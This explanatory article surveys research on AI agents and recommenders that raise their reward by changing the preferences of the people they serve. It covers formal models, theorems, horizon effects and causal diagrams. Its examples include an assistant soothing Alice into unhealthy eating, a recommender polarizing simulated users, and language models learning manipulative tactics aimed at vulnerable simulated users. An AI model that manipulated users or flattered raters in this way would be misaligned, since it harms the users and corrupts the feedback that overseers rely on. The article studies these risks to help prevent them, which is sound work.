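# When an AI agent that serves human preferences gains by changing them

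## An agent that serves preferences it can also change

Engineers build many AI systems to find out what a person wants and act on it. A video site picks clips for a viewer, and a chatbot helps its user plan the week's meals. The usual methods treat the person's wants as fixed, but wants change, and the system can be one of the causes. If the person comes to want something easier to supply, the system's score goes up, even though it may not have served them any better.

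*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks an AI assistant to help her live more healthily. She tells it to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. It is unclear whether the assistant should refuse, out of respect for the preference she formed when planning ahead, or comply, out of respect for her autonomy when she makes the new request.

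Now suppose the developers trained the assistant to maximize Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned in training that she ends up more satisfied if it soothes her worries about her health than if it keeps encouraging her to eat well. The highest-scoring behavior is then to soothe her and support the routine of unhealthy eating that follows. Alice ends up satisfied and endorses what the assistant did, but the Alice who gave the original instruction might find the outcome horrifying and call it manipulation. It is unclear which of her preferences the assistant should serve, as it would be if she had changed her mind unaided, but here the assistant also stands to gain from the answer.

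### The agent and its principal

Alice is the *principal*, the person whose preferences the agent should serve. An agent here is any system that takes in information and chooses actions. A *reward function* is a rule that assigns a number to each action and its outcome, and researchers use it to represent what a person wants at one time. Alice's reward function gives an evening of fast food a low number while she worries about her health and a higher number once she has stopped worrying.

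A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does in each situation. The *horizon* is the number of future steps whose reward the agent counts. An agent with a horizon of one step is *myopic*, meaning that only tonight's dinner affects its score. With a horizon of a year of dinners, a policy that scores badly tonight can still have a higher total score than the alternatives.

In the textbook setting, a single reward function R applies throughout the whole period. The best policy has the highest expected sum of R(s, a, s′) over the horizon, where s is the situation, a is the action and s′ is the situation that follows. Carroll and colleagues replace the single R with a family of reward functions R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind, and let the agent's actions affect which θ comes next. Two of these functions can assign different rewards to the same dinner, so somebody has to decide which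 reward goes into the sum.

Agents often get their policies from *reinforcement learning*, in which the system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts so that actions that led to higher total reward become more likely. The procedure does not distinguish reward earned by serving a person's preferences from reward earned by changing them. The way those preferences respond to the agent is another regularity in its environment, like restaurant closing times.

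Much of the research on this problem concerns *recommender systems*, which choose the posts, videos or products that each user of a site sees. Their usual goal is engagement, which companies measure by clicks, viewing time or replies. At each step the system shows a short list, the user picks something from it, and the pick feeds into the next list. Designers traditionally made these systems myopic, meaning that they pursued only immediate engagement. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a growing trend towards training them for long-term engagement instead, typically with reinforcement learning. The paper also points out that the standard engagement measures don't count a change in the user's preferences as good or bad. A system could overwrite those preferences completely and still score well, as long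 as the user stayed engaged.

A *value-learning agent* infers what its principal wants from evidence such as choices or ratings, then acts on what it infers. A recommender that estimates a viewer's tastes from past clicks is a rough example, and Alice's assistant is a more ambitious one.

### What changes in the person

Such an agent can learn what Alice wants, change what she wants, change what she believes, or get better ratings from her without changing what she wants. These are easy to confuse, and a rising score could come from any of them. The problem in Alice's case is the change in what she wants, a *preference shift*.

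Learning a person's preferences should not change them, but sometimes it does. In slides for a workshop on AI safety, Franklin (2022) cites an experiment by Hall, Johansson and Strandberg in which people stated their preferences and the experimenters then secretly altered the answers. Participants often changed their views to match the altered answers. A recommender that guesses a user's tastes wrongly and presents the guess as the user's own taste might have a similar effect.

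Learning people's preferences also gives an agent the knowledge it needs to influence them. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) argue that a system must learn human values before it can serve them, and that it will inevitably learn about human irrationality in the process. It may mistake the irrationality for a value and optimize for it. Even if it distinguishes the two, it knows where people's judgment is weak, which Gorman and Armstrong consider a danger in itself.

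Changing a belief is also different from changing a preference. If the assistant tells Alice that a certain burger is low in salt and she orders it, she has a new belief about the burger, which may be true or false, but she wants to be healthy just as much as before. In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, the forum user zdgroff (2021) counted preferences as changed only if the person would want something different while knowing the same things. By that standard, a viewer who discovers a new YouTube channel and then clicks on its other videos may not have changed preferences. Ozzie Gooen replied that the line between preferences and information looked thin, and asked which side a disagreement over abortion would fall on.

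Alice's case is hard to classify as a change in belief or a change in wants. If the assistant soothes her by persuading her that the risks are small, it has changed a belief. If it soothes her until she cares less about risks she still acknowledges, it has changed a want. An observer who saw only her food orders could not tell which had happened. Measurements of persuasion don't settle the question either. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) scores how far people's opinions move after they read an AI's answer, from −100 to +100, with positive numbers for movement towards the AI's stance. A high score is evidence that an opinion changed, but it doesn't show whether any want changed too.

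The remaining possibility is that Alice rates the assistant more highly even though what she wants hasn't changed. Developers commonly train a chatbot on people's judgments about which of its answers are better. Carroll and colleagues note in the 2024 paper that, without special measures, this training may lead a model to win these comparisons by flattering the raters or hiding information from them. The raters then still want the same things, but their feedback is a faulty measure of what they want.

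Clicks can mislead in the same way. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study that surveyed 715 users of X about their personal values and compared the answers with the posts in their feeds. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that agreed with them. Users engage more with content they disagree with, and the algorithm treats engagement as interest. A feed can therefore gain engagement without changing anyone's values. When a feed fills with material that a user would once have avoided, that doesn't by itself show whether the user's tastes have changed or the algorithm has just found what provokes them.

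Some formal models do not separate preferences from beliefs and emotions. The θ in the 2024 paper stands for the person's whole "cognitive state", which includes all three and anything else that affects how they evaluate an outcome. Carroll and colleagues chose this because existing methods for learning rewards from people cannot separate these factors. Such a method might infer that a weak chess player is trying to lose, or that people who click on clickbait prefer it. So they define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would output if someone applied it to that person in their current state. If someone applied the method to the same person twice, eighty years apart, it would almost certainly return two different functions.

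Under this definition, "reward change" covers too much. Someone who turns down breakfast because they have just eaten it may count as having undergone a change of reward function. Carroll and colleagues find that debatable, and they think it strange to count a pure change of belief. They would prefer to model beliefs separately where possible, but they note that doing so also involves value judgments. For example, a designer might score every outcome by how the person would judge it with correct beliefs, so that the agent could not gain by deceiving them. A theorem about cognitive states therefore applies to preference shifts, but also to other changes, such as changes of belief.

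### Effects and incentives

People's preferences change even without AI. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats such change as natural and is concerned only with large or rapid shifts that the system mainly drives, especially those that leave the person worse off. Judging an agent's effect on someone's preferences therefore requires a comparison with their *natural preference evolution*, which is how the preferences would have developed without the agent, or under a specified condition that stands in for its absence. This comparison is seldom easy, because a teenager's taste in music, for example, would have changed over two years anyway, and a fair baseline depends on culture and stage of life.

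Agents very commonly affect the preferences they serve. In a 2022 paper on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues assume that any policy for choosing content, even a myopic one, will have some influence on what users prefer. An incentive to influence preferences is narrower. Roughly, an agent has one when every policy that achieves the best score influences preferences. The exact definition requires the reward functions set out above and a formal stand-in for the agent's absence.

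An effect can exist with no incentive behind it. In the experiment in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), which concerns AI advice that adapts its style and context to the user, participants reconsidered their rankings more often and moved them closer to the AI's. The researchers detected no corresponding change in how participants evaluated the AI. Had those evaluations been the AI's only source of reward, training would have had no reason to favor the influence, and no reason to discourage it either. (A ranking can also move because a belief did, so the experiment illustrates the gap between effect and reward and says little about wants.)

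Even if the best-scoring policy involves changing people, training may never find it. zdgroff suspected this was true of the algorithms of 2021, because making people more predictable is hard and the gains from it might be lost in the noise or be trivial compared with the gains from showing people what they already like. A system may also change people only as a side effect. For example, a feed may radicalize its users by showing them extreme political content merely because that content attracts clicks today. To distinguish a strategy from a side effect, another participant in the thread suggested asking whether training would still select a system that shows so much extreme content if that content did not make people's views any more predictable. If it would, the change in the users played no part in the system's success. This test has the advantage of avoiding the question of what an algorithm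 intends, on which the thread had made little progress.

### Russell's argument about clicks

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the best-known version of this worry in *Human Compatible* (2019). Algorithms that select content on social media are typically designed to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items presented. Russell wrote that the solution is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than simply to present items the user likes. The algorithm can then keep supplying items it predicts the user will click on, which raises revenue. He added that people with more extreme political views tend to click more predictably, so moving users towards the extremes would be profitable. The Wired opinion article *AI Algorithms Need FDA-Style Drug Trials* (2019), which Russell wrote with Olaf Groth and Mark Nitzberg, traces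 the problem to the designers' simple mistake of assuming that human tastes are fixed.

The argument does not require the algorithm to understand people. In a later interview with the World Economic Forum, Russell explained that such an algorithm represents each person only as a click history, perhaps the last thousand items it presented and whether the person clicked on each. The policy takes that history and returns the next item to send. Training adjusts the policy to raise the long-term rate of clicking. If some chain of items turns users into people who click more, training can lead the policy to send that chain without anyone at the company planning it and without the system knowing that human beings exist. Russell thought that the platforms had probably not intended this result, and that a system that understood human psychology could be much more effective at changing users.

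Russell's argument was about what the objective rewards, and he offered no measurements of users' preferences to support it. In the book he nonetheless lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. He was more careful in the interview. Asked how AI drives polarization, he said that "we actually don't know the answer", because the companies keep the relevant data to themselves. He called the available evidence suggestive but not conclusive, and his claim that algorithms have learned to manipulate people was based on mathematical models. How much the evidence supports him is still disputed. In the 2022 paper on recommenders, he and his co-authors write that the extent of such influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

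This reasoning holds only if the system can change its users' preferences, the users then click enough more to make up for any clicks lost along the way, and the system's horizon is long enough for the later clicks to count. Alice's assistant meets the corresponding conditions because they were built into the example. An actual agent may not, so we still need to ask when changing a principal's preferences raises the agent's score.

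## When changing a person's preferences raises the agent's score

The family of reward functions R_θ belongs to a model in which one can calculate this gain. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues call it the *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process*, or DR-MDP. It extends the Markov decision process, the textbook model of an agent that acts step by step, and has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the outside world
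- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person
- A, the actions open to the agent
- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ), the probability that the world and the person move to states sₜ₊₁ and θₜ₊₁, given their present states and the agent's action
- R_θ, one reward function for each θ in Θ

Each R_θ covers every action in every state, including actions the agent would take only after the person had changed. For example, while Alice is worried about her health, she already has a view on what her assistant should do on a later evening when she has stopped worrying.

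To settle which rewards go into the sum, a designer has to choose an objective, which assigns a number to the whole history of states, actions and θs. Carroll and colleagues argue that a designer who instead counts θ as part of the state, and uses a single reward function that depends on it, still makes this choice implicitly. The most natural reading of such a function scores each step by the preferences the person holds at that step, which is one of several possible objectives.

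It is called *real-time reward*. Over a horizon of H steps it is the sum

U_RT = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), for t = 0 to H − 1.

Recommender systems that learn to maximize total clicks come close to scoring each step by the user's preferences at that step, since each click depends on what the user prefers when the item appears. Other objectives score every step by the person's initial preferences, or every step by their final ones.

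### Influence compared with doing nothing

To define influence, Carroll and colleagues assume that the agent has a "do nothing" action, and they call the policy that always takes it π_noop. Natural preference evolution is the probability distribution over sequences θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1} that results from π_noop. A policy influences the person if it produces a different distribution. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every optimal policy under it influences the person. If even one optimal policy leaves the distribution unchanged, there is no incentive, because the agent can get the top score without influencing the person.

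This definition covers both welcome and unwelcome influence, and it covers keeping a person in a state they would otherwise have left. It also covers side effects. Carroll and colleagues give the example of an agent rewarded only for acting as randomly as possible. If random actions happen to change the person, every optimal policy changes the person, so there is an incentive under this definition even though the change itself adds no reward.

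The definition also depends on what counts as doing nothing. A video feed always shows something, so the analyst has to choose some default content to count as doing nothing and judge every other policy against it.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The paper's main example concerns Bob, who does not believe in conspiracy theories and does not want to see any. At each step the system can show him conspiracy content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one. It can also do nothing, in which case he has his original outlook at the next step. The outside world has only one state, so nothing changes except Bob. These are his rewards, which the appendix sets out in full for a second example with identical mathematics:

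| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system shows Bob conspiracy content at every step. Original Bob rates the first showing −100. That showing converts him, and converted Bob rates every later showing 100. The total over H steps is −100 + 100(H − 1), or 100H − 200. A system that always does nothing gets 10H.

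With a horizon of one step, influence yields a total reward of −100 and inaction yields 10. With two steps the totals are 0 and 20, and with three they are 100 and 30. The totals are equal at H = 200/90, or about 2.2, so every optimal policy converts Bob when the horizon is three or more steps. Delaying the conversion does not help, because each step of delay replaces a reward of 100 with a reward of 10. Real-time reward therefore creates an influence incentive, even if the system reads its data correctly, because Bob does evaluate the content at 100 once he is converted.

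A defender of real-time reward might say that −100 is too small. If Bob truly dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should give the first showing a penalty large enough to outweigh all the steps that follow. Carroll and colleagues answer that converted Bob could then raise his own numbers in response, and the two could keep doing this forever. They add that summing the two Bobs' rewards assumes a common scale for a person's evaluations at different times, which is contested.

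In the second example, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch, to go and work out. When tired, Diana gives the nudge −100, but once energized, she gives it 100. The calculation comes out the same as it does for Bob, though many people would welcome this influence. It shows that the agent gains from the change, not whether the change is bad.

### Where the gain comes from

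Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game in which a human and a robot share a kitchen. A finished dish earns 25 points and requires three deliveries of onions and one of a plate. The human also enjoys making deliveries, so each onion adds θ to the reward and each plate adds 1 − θ. A human who cares only about plates (θ = 0) therefore gets 1 extra point per dish, while one who cares only about onions (θ = 1) gets 3. People in this model come to like what they do, so each onion they deliver moves θ halfway towards 1. A robot that maximizes real-time reward can gain by blocking the plates until the human gives up, starts carrying onions and comes to prefer it.

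Preferences also differ in strength. In another of the paper's examples, the person at first scores inaction 5 and influence 0. Influence puts them into a state where they still prefer inaction but score both options higher, 25 for inaction and 20 for influence. Any inaction returns them to the first state. Over ten steps, constant inaction earns 50, while influencing the person nine times and stopping for the last step earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. The best policy under real-time reward therefore influences the person at every step except the last, even though they prefer inaction in both states. Carroll and colleagues see this as a reason to doubt the objective itself.

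Russell stressed the gain that comes from making users more predictable. A system gets more clicks from a user who clicks on one known kind of item nine times in ten than from a user who clicks on everything half the time. Predictability helps even more directly if the designers score the system on the accuracy of its predictions. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that such a system can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its users until they are easier to predict. It can also raise its score by driving away the users who are hard to predict. The average user then changes although no individual user wants anything new, so a shift in an audience's preferences is weak evidence that anyone's preferences have changed.

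### A general condition

Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of DR-MDPs, influencing the person must eventually score higher than not influencing them. These DR-MDPs have finitely many states and actions, exactly two reward functions, θ₀ and θ₁, and deterministic transitions, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. The person starts with θ₀ and moves to θ₁ only if the agent takes one particular action in one particular state that it can reach, and the change is permanent.

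Write r̄(π, s, θ) for the average real-time reward per step that policy π earns in the long run when it starts from state s and preferences θ. Let s₀ be the starting state, s′ the state immediately after the influencing action, and Π₀ the set of policies that never change the person. Theorem 1 is then as follows. If some policy π satisfies

r̄(π, s′, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε, with the maximum taken over all π₀ in Π₀,

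for some positive ε, then for every sufficiently long horizon, all policies that are optimal under real-time reward change the person's preferences.

The proof compares the running total of a policy that influences the person with that of a policy that doesn't. The first policy takes the shortest route to the influencing state, takes the influencing action and then collects a higher average score. It may lose a lot on the way, but that loss is fixed, and afterwards it gains on the other policy by at least ε per step on average. With a long enough horizon, it overtakes any given policy that doesn't influence the person. A finite model has only finitely many such policies, so some horizon is long enough for all of them.

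The condition doesn't depend on how much the original person objects to being changed. That objection is part of the fixed loss, and the agent's later gains eventually exceed any finite loss. A bigger penalty from original Bob would therefore only postpone his conversion.

One long-run average has to be strictly greater than the other. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which the influenced person yields a score of 1 at every step, while the uninfluenced person, after the first step, yields 2 and 0 alternately. The long-run averages are equal, and however long the horizon gets, influence is optimal when the number of steps is odd and suboptimal when it is even.

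It is less clear how far the theorem holds beyond its assumptions. Bob's case falls outside the class it covers because his preferences revert as soon as the system stops. The result still holds for him, since the system can keep his preferences changed and earn 100 a step while doing so. If people's preferences drifted back at random, or if keeping them changed lowered the agent's score, the agent's average after subtracting the losses from that upkeep might not exceed what it could earn by leaving people alone. The theorem also doesn't specify how long "sufficiently long" is.

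### What a longer horizon does

Earlier papers disagreed about whether short horizons are safer than long ones. Some recommended keeping systems myopic to prevent influence, while others gave examples of influence at a horizon of one step, or suggested that a longer horizon could remove it. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these positions by separating three effects of the horizon, all of which appear in one constructed example in their appendix.

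In that example, leaving the person alone gives the agent a reward of 1 per step. Changing the person takes two steps, each of which lowers the agent's score by 10. After the change, the agent receives a reward of 9, then 8, then 7, and so on until the rewards become negative.

| Horizon | Total without influence | Total with influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | not possible |
| 2 | 2 | −20 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
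| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

With a horizon of one step, the agent cannot complete the influence in time. In general, an agent cannot carry out during training any influence that takes more steps than its horizon. With a horizon of two to five steps, the agent could change the person but would not gain enough score to make up for what it lost by doing so. With six to fifteen steps, the influence raises its total score. At sixteen steps, the long-term damage outweighs the earlier gains, so the agent's best policy is again to leave the person alone.

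According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, which attracts clicks but eventually loses users' trust. However, changing the horizon affects every kind of influence. A horizon long enough to discourage clickbait could also be long enough for the system to learn that it can encourage addictive use. This possibility is hypothetical, and the paper leaves open whether real recommenders learn such strategies.

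Clickbait also shows why a myopic agent can have an influence incentive. In the paper's model, a user who still trusts the feed gives clickbait a higher immediate reward than real news. Seeing clickbait leaves the user disillusioned, which lowers the rewards they give afterwards. An agent that looks only one step ahead therefore serves clickbait to every user who still trusts the feed, while an agent that looks further ahead serves news except at the last step of a fixed-length run, when there are no later rewards to lose.

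The myopic agent's score rises because clickbait raises it immediately, not because the user has changed. The user's disillusionment is a by-product that would lower the score if the agent counted later steps. The case still meets the definition of an influence incentive because every optimal myopic policy changes the user compared with the "do nothing" default, which here is showing news. Carroll and colleagues admit that this default is somewhat arbitrary.

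A myopic system never converts the original Bob, because that would score −100 instead of 10. But if someone else has already converted him, the system shows him more conspiracy content, because that scores 100 instead of −100, and this keeps him from reverting.

It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Suppose a recommender always picks the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session, and its developers regularly retrain the predictor on data from the latest version. The system only compares options for the next video, but each prediction includes watch time from the rest of the session. Carroll and colleagues show that repeated retraining of this kind amounts to a standard reinforcement-learning procedure. If the predictions are accurate enough, it converges on the policy that maximizes watch time over the whole session. They add that the effect may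 be weaker in practice because accurate predictions are difficult to get, users and content keep changing, and real platforms filter and re-rank what the predictor selects.

### Myopic learners that recover the incentive

Krueger and colleagues studied another way a system can lose its myopia. They call an incentive *present* if some behavior would improve performance, and *hidden* if the learner would not learn that behavior more often than chance, however much capacity and training it had. Making a recommender myopic hides the incentive to change users but leaves it present. A later change to the training procedure could then reveal it, even if the performance measure stays the same.

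They built two simple environments, which they call unit tests, to detect this. In the first, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, and it loses points according to the squared error. The best prediction is zero for both if the learner isn't trying to influence them. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. A learner fails the test to the extent that it accepts extra error now to make its task easier later.

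The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting although both would be better off if both cooperated. Here the agent plays against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 1/2 to the present reward and takes 1 from the next. An agent that always defects therefore averages −1/2, while one that always cooperates averages 0. A myopic learner should still defect, because it counts only the present reward. Cooperation is therefore the sign that the learner is responding to the hidden incentive.

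Ordinary myopic learners passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, a common technique that trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Each learner remained fully myopic and the measure of performance stayed the same, but with large populations the learners often failed. Failures were more common with bigger populations, which are more likely to include an exceptional cooperator, and with shorter intervals, which mean more rounds of selection.

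Part of the explanation is that selection operates over a longer period than any single learner does, so the scores being compared include the benefits of a learner's earlier cooperation. This cannot fully explain the failures, because they also occurred when selection took place after every step. The researchers proposed that selection also favors learners that cooperate because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago, so its present reward tends to be higher.

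They tested the two mechanisms separately. When they replaced population-based training with an outer learning algorithm that maximized reward summed over the interval, cooperation appeared only for intervals longer than one step, as expected from the time-scale explanation. To test the correlation, they used Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action in each situation, with no outer loop and no weight on future reward. The learner mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs. Because it usually repeats its last move, it mostly samples cooperation after cooperation (reward 0) and defection after defection (reward −1/2), so cooperation can look as good as defection. But this happened only with a particular starting state and one artificial memory of having defected. Without such a start, the learner always came to defect.

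A further experiment supports the account. The researchers rotated learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefited whichever learner came next. Cooperation fell to near the baseline in most conditions, but it still reached as much as 20% with ten learners and selection at every step.

These tests involve no people. Cooperating stands in for any act that gives up reward now to create a situation that yields more reward later, as the first step of converting Bob does. The tests show that a designer cannot infer a system's effective horizon from the horizon of its inner learning rule. In the researchers' simulated news recommender, which does have users, the same selection loop produced faster and larger drift in users' interests.

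### A recommender that polarizes its users

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) trained a recommender explicitly to maximize long-term clicks. It makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and receives a reward of 1 for each click. A reward one step later counts for 99.9% as much as a reward now, so later clicks matter almost as much as immediate ones. The recommender's only inputs are how many posts it has shown from each source and how many the user has clicked.

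Each simulated user consists of three click probabilities, one per source. A "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 0.1 chance for each of the other sources. The training population also included a moderate left user, a centrist, and right-wing counterparts of the first two. Kasirzadeh and Evans let users change in one way, inspired by research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarization. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, their probability of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a maximum probability of 0.75. Right-wing users respond to left-wing posts in the corresponding way, and centrists do not change.

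The researchers trained the recommender with tabular Q-learning rather than the neural-network version because the tabular form provably converges on the optimal policy. A neural network might settle on a harmless policy even if a tampering policy scored higher. The researchers then ran 10,000 evaluation episodes with each user.

With a left-wing user, the learned policy spent roughly the first quarter of the episode on centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed what kind of user it was serving. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing posts, although the user rarely clicked on them. In the second half it mostly showed left-wing posts, which the user was by then more eager to see. It did the reverse with right-wing users and showed centrist users what they already liked. The same phases appeared with four kinds of user that were not included in the recommender's training.

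Showing right-wing posts to a strong left user can raise the agent's total clicks. If the user's chance of clicking a left-wing post rises from 0.4 to the maximum of 0.75, each later left-wing post brings 0.35 more clicks on average, or about five more over the second half of an episode. Each right-wing post shown during the polarizing phase brings at least 0.3 fewer clicks than a left-wing post would. The net gain is therefore modest, and it would disappear if the episode ended shortly after that phase.

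Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a simpler baseline policy, which recommends at random for the first third of the episode and then sticks to the source with the best record so far. It collected similar total rewards. They see this as adding to the concern, because training repeatedly converged on the polarizing policy even though a policy not designed to polarize was almost as good. The result also means that the polarizing policy gained little, so a small penalty on influence might have been enough to make the baseline score higher in this environment.

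Kasirzadeh and Evans also give a more precise version of a test raised in zdgroff's forum thread, which distinguishes changing users' preferences as a strategy from changing them as a side effect. The test compares the learned policy with the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. If the two policies differ in any situation, the recommender is exploiting that effect.

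Like the unit tests, the simulation shows that a learner can find a gain its designers put there. It provides no evidence that real users respond this way or that a commercial system would detect it if they did. Kasirzadeh and Evans call their model of polarization greatly simplified, and they recommend repeating the experiment with neural networks, longer episodes and users who also change for outside reasons. They also use the words "preference", "opinion", "belief" and "interest" interchangeably, so the rise in click probability could equally represent a change in what users believe or in what they want.

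Later simulations have more elaborate users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned manipulative tactics. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with the rest. Identifying vulnerable users resembles the profiling phase in the political recommender. However, the reward was positive feedback, which a model can get without changing what anyone wants.

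Work from 2026 often uses language models to simulate users. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) gives each simulated user a persona, a memory and the ability to reflect, and compares how different recommenders narrow what these users see. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) reviews similar simulations of whole social networks, many of which compare recommendation rules that the researchers chose. Such studies can show how a recommender affects its users, but a narrower feed or a more polarized network does not by itself show that the recommender scored higher because its users changed.

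*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) comes closer to the conditions of the theorem. Its simulator infers from each user's history how that user engages with content, and its predictions of users' reactions serve as rewards for training a recommendation policy. The simulator is meant to improve recommendations, and the paper does not study the gain from changing users. If such a simulator captured how users change in response to what they see, a policy trained in it could gain by changing them, as the political recommender did. Researchers could check for this by comparing that policy with one trained on users whose preferences stay fixed.

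## How a causal diagram shows what an agent gains by controlling

A *causal influence diagram* can sometimes show, before anyone builds the system, that an agent would gain nothing by changing its users' preferences. The diagram is a graph of causes and effects that marks the agent's decisions and its utilities, the quantities it maximizes. Designers can often draw one without knowing how strong any of the effects are. Training a second policy on users whose preferences stay fixed would also reveal a gain, but only after someone had built the system.

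### A diagram of a recommender

One example in *Agent Incentives* (2021) is a system that picks posts for a user in order to get clicks. Five variables are enough to describe it:

- original opinions, which the user holds before the system acts
- the system's model of those opinions
- the posts it shows, which are its decision
- influenced opinions, which the user holds after seeing the posts
- clicks, which are its utility

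In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) uses "opinions" and "preferences" interchangeably when discussing this example, so the variable covers what the user wants as well as what the user believes.

An arrow from one variable to another means that the first may directly affect the second. Original opinions affect the model, and the model affects the posts, because the system uses its estimate to choose them. Original opinions also affect influenced opinions, since people keep much of what they thought before. The posts affect clicks in two ways. Some posts are simply more tempting, which gives a direct arrow from posts to clicks. Posts can also change the user, who then clicks differently:

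posts → influenced opinions → clicks

Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one, because a missing arrow rules out a direct effect, while a drawn arrow only allows for it. This diagram has no arrow from posts to original opinions, because the system cannot change the past. It has an arrow from influenced opinions to clicks, because "clicks" includes those the user makes after their opinions change. A diagram for a myopic recommender would leave out that arrow.

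### Changing one effect at a time

The diagram summarizes a *structural causal influence model*. In this model, every variable except the decision has a function that computes its value from the variables with arrows into it and from a random input of its own. For influenced opinions the function is

influenced opinions = f(original opinions, posts, ε),

where ε stands for everything the diagram leaves out, such as the user's mood that day. The random inputs are independent of one another. The decision has no function until the agent's policy provides one.

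Once an analyst fixes the policy and the random inputs, every variable has exactly one value. The analyst can then change one thing and work out what would have happened to the same user on the same day. For any variable X, X_d is the value X would have if the decision were d.

To isolate the effect that passes through X, the analyst runs the model twice. The first time, the analyst replaces the actual decision with d and records the value of X. The second time, the analyst restores the actual decision but holds X at the recorded value. The resulting utility, written U_{X_d}, is the utility if only X responded to d. It is a *nested counterfactual* because the second hypothetical uses the value of X from the first.

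An *instrumental control incentive* on X exists, given the agent's observations o, if for every optimal policy π* there is some alternative decision d for which

E_π*[U_{X_d} | o] ≠ E_π*[U | o].

The definition published in *Agent Incentives* leaves the words "some alternative decision" unstated, but *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), a forerunner of that paper, includes them. Everitt, Fox and colleagues offer a more intuitive reading in a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. They imagine that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and another that has all the remaining effects. If the first copy affects utility, there is an incentive on X.

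In an invented example, a recommender chooses between a rousing post and a plain one, each of which draws 0.3 clicks on average when the user sees it. The rousing post leaves the user roused, and a roused user makes 0.5 clicks later, while a user who has seen the plain post makes 0.3. The rousing post therefore leads to 0.8 clicks in total and the plain post to 0.6, so the only optimal policy is to show the rousing post.

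If the rousing post stays on the screen but the user's opinions respond as they would to the plain post, the user makes 0.3 clicks now and 0.3 later, for a total of 0.6. Since 0.6 differs from 0.8, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on influenced opinions. In this example, the rousing post's whole advantage comes from its effect on the user.

### The test on the diagram

The calculation required every number in the model. *Agent Incentives* also proves that a test on the diagram alone can rule out the incentive. A diagram with one decision allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a path of arrows from the decision through X to a utility.

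The test is *sound*, meaning it never rules out an incentive that exists. If no path leads from the decision to X, changing the decision cannot change X, so X_d equals X. If no path leads from X to a utility, X may change but the utility will not. In both cases U_{X_d} equals U for every setting of the random inputs, so the two expected values are equal too.

The test is also *complete*, meaning no other test using only the diagram could exclude more. To prove this, Carey takes any diagram with such a path and constructs a model in which the incentive exists. The agent chooses 0 or 1, each variable along the path copies the one before it, and every other variable is always 0. The utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal choice is 1. If X responds as though the agent had chosen 0, that 0 passes along the rest of the path and the utility falls from 1 to 0.

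That model may look nothing like the actual system, so finding a path does not prove that the incentive exists. For example, if roused users made 0.3 later clicks, like everyone else, the recommender's diagram could keep all its arrows, but the incentive would be gone. Only the absence of a path is conclusive, because it rules out the incentive.

An older concept, *value of control*, covers more variables. A variable has value of control if the agent could score higher by setting it directly, even if none of the agent's available decisions affect it. The recommender would score higher if its users arrived already roused, so their original opinions can have value of control, though not an instrumental control incentive, because no path leads from the posts to those opinions. Carey and colleagues narrowed the concept in 2020 because earlier work based on value of control had overstated what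 shapes an agent's behavior. By the older standard, a chess program always has an incentive to control whether its opponent resigns immediately, even if it has no way to do so.

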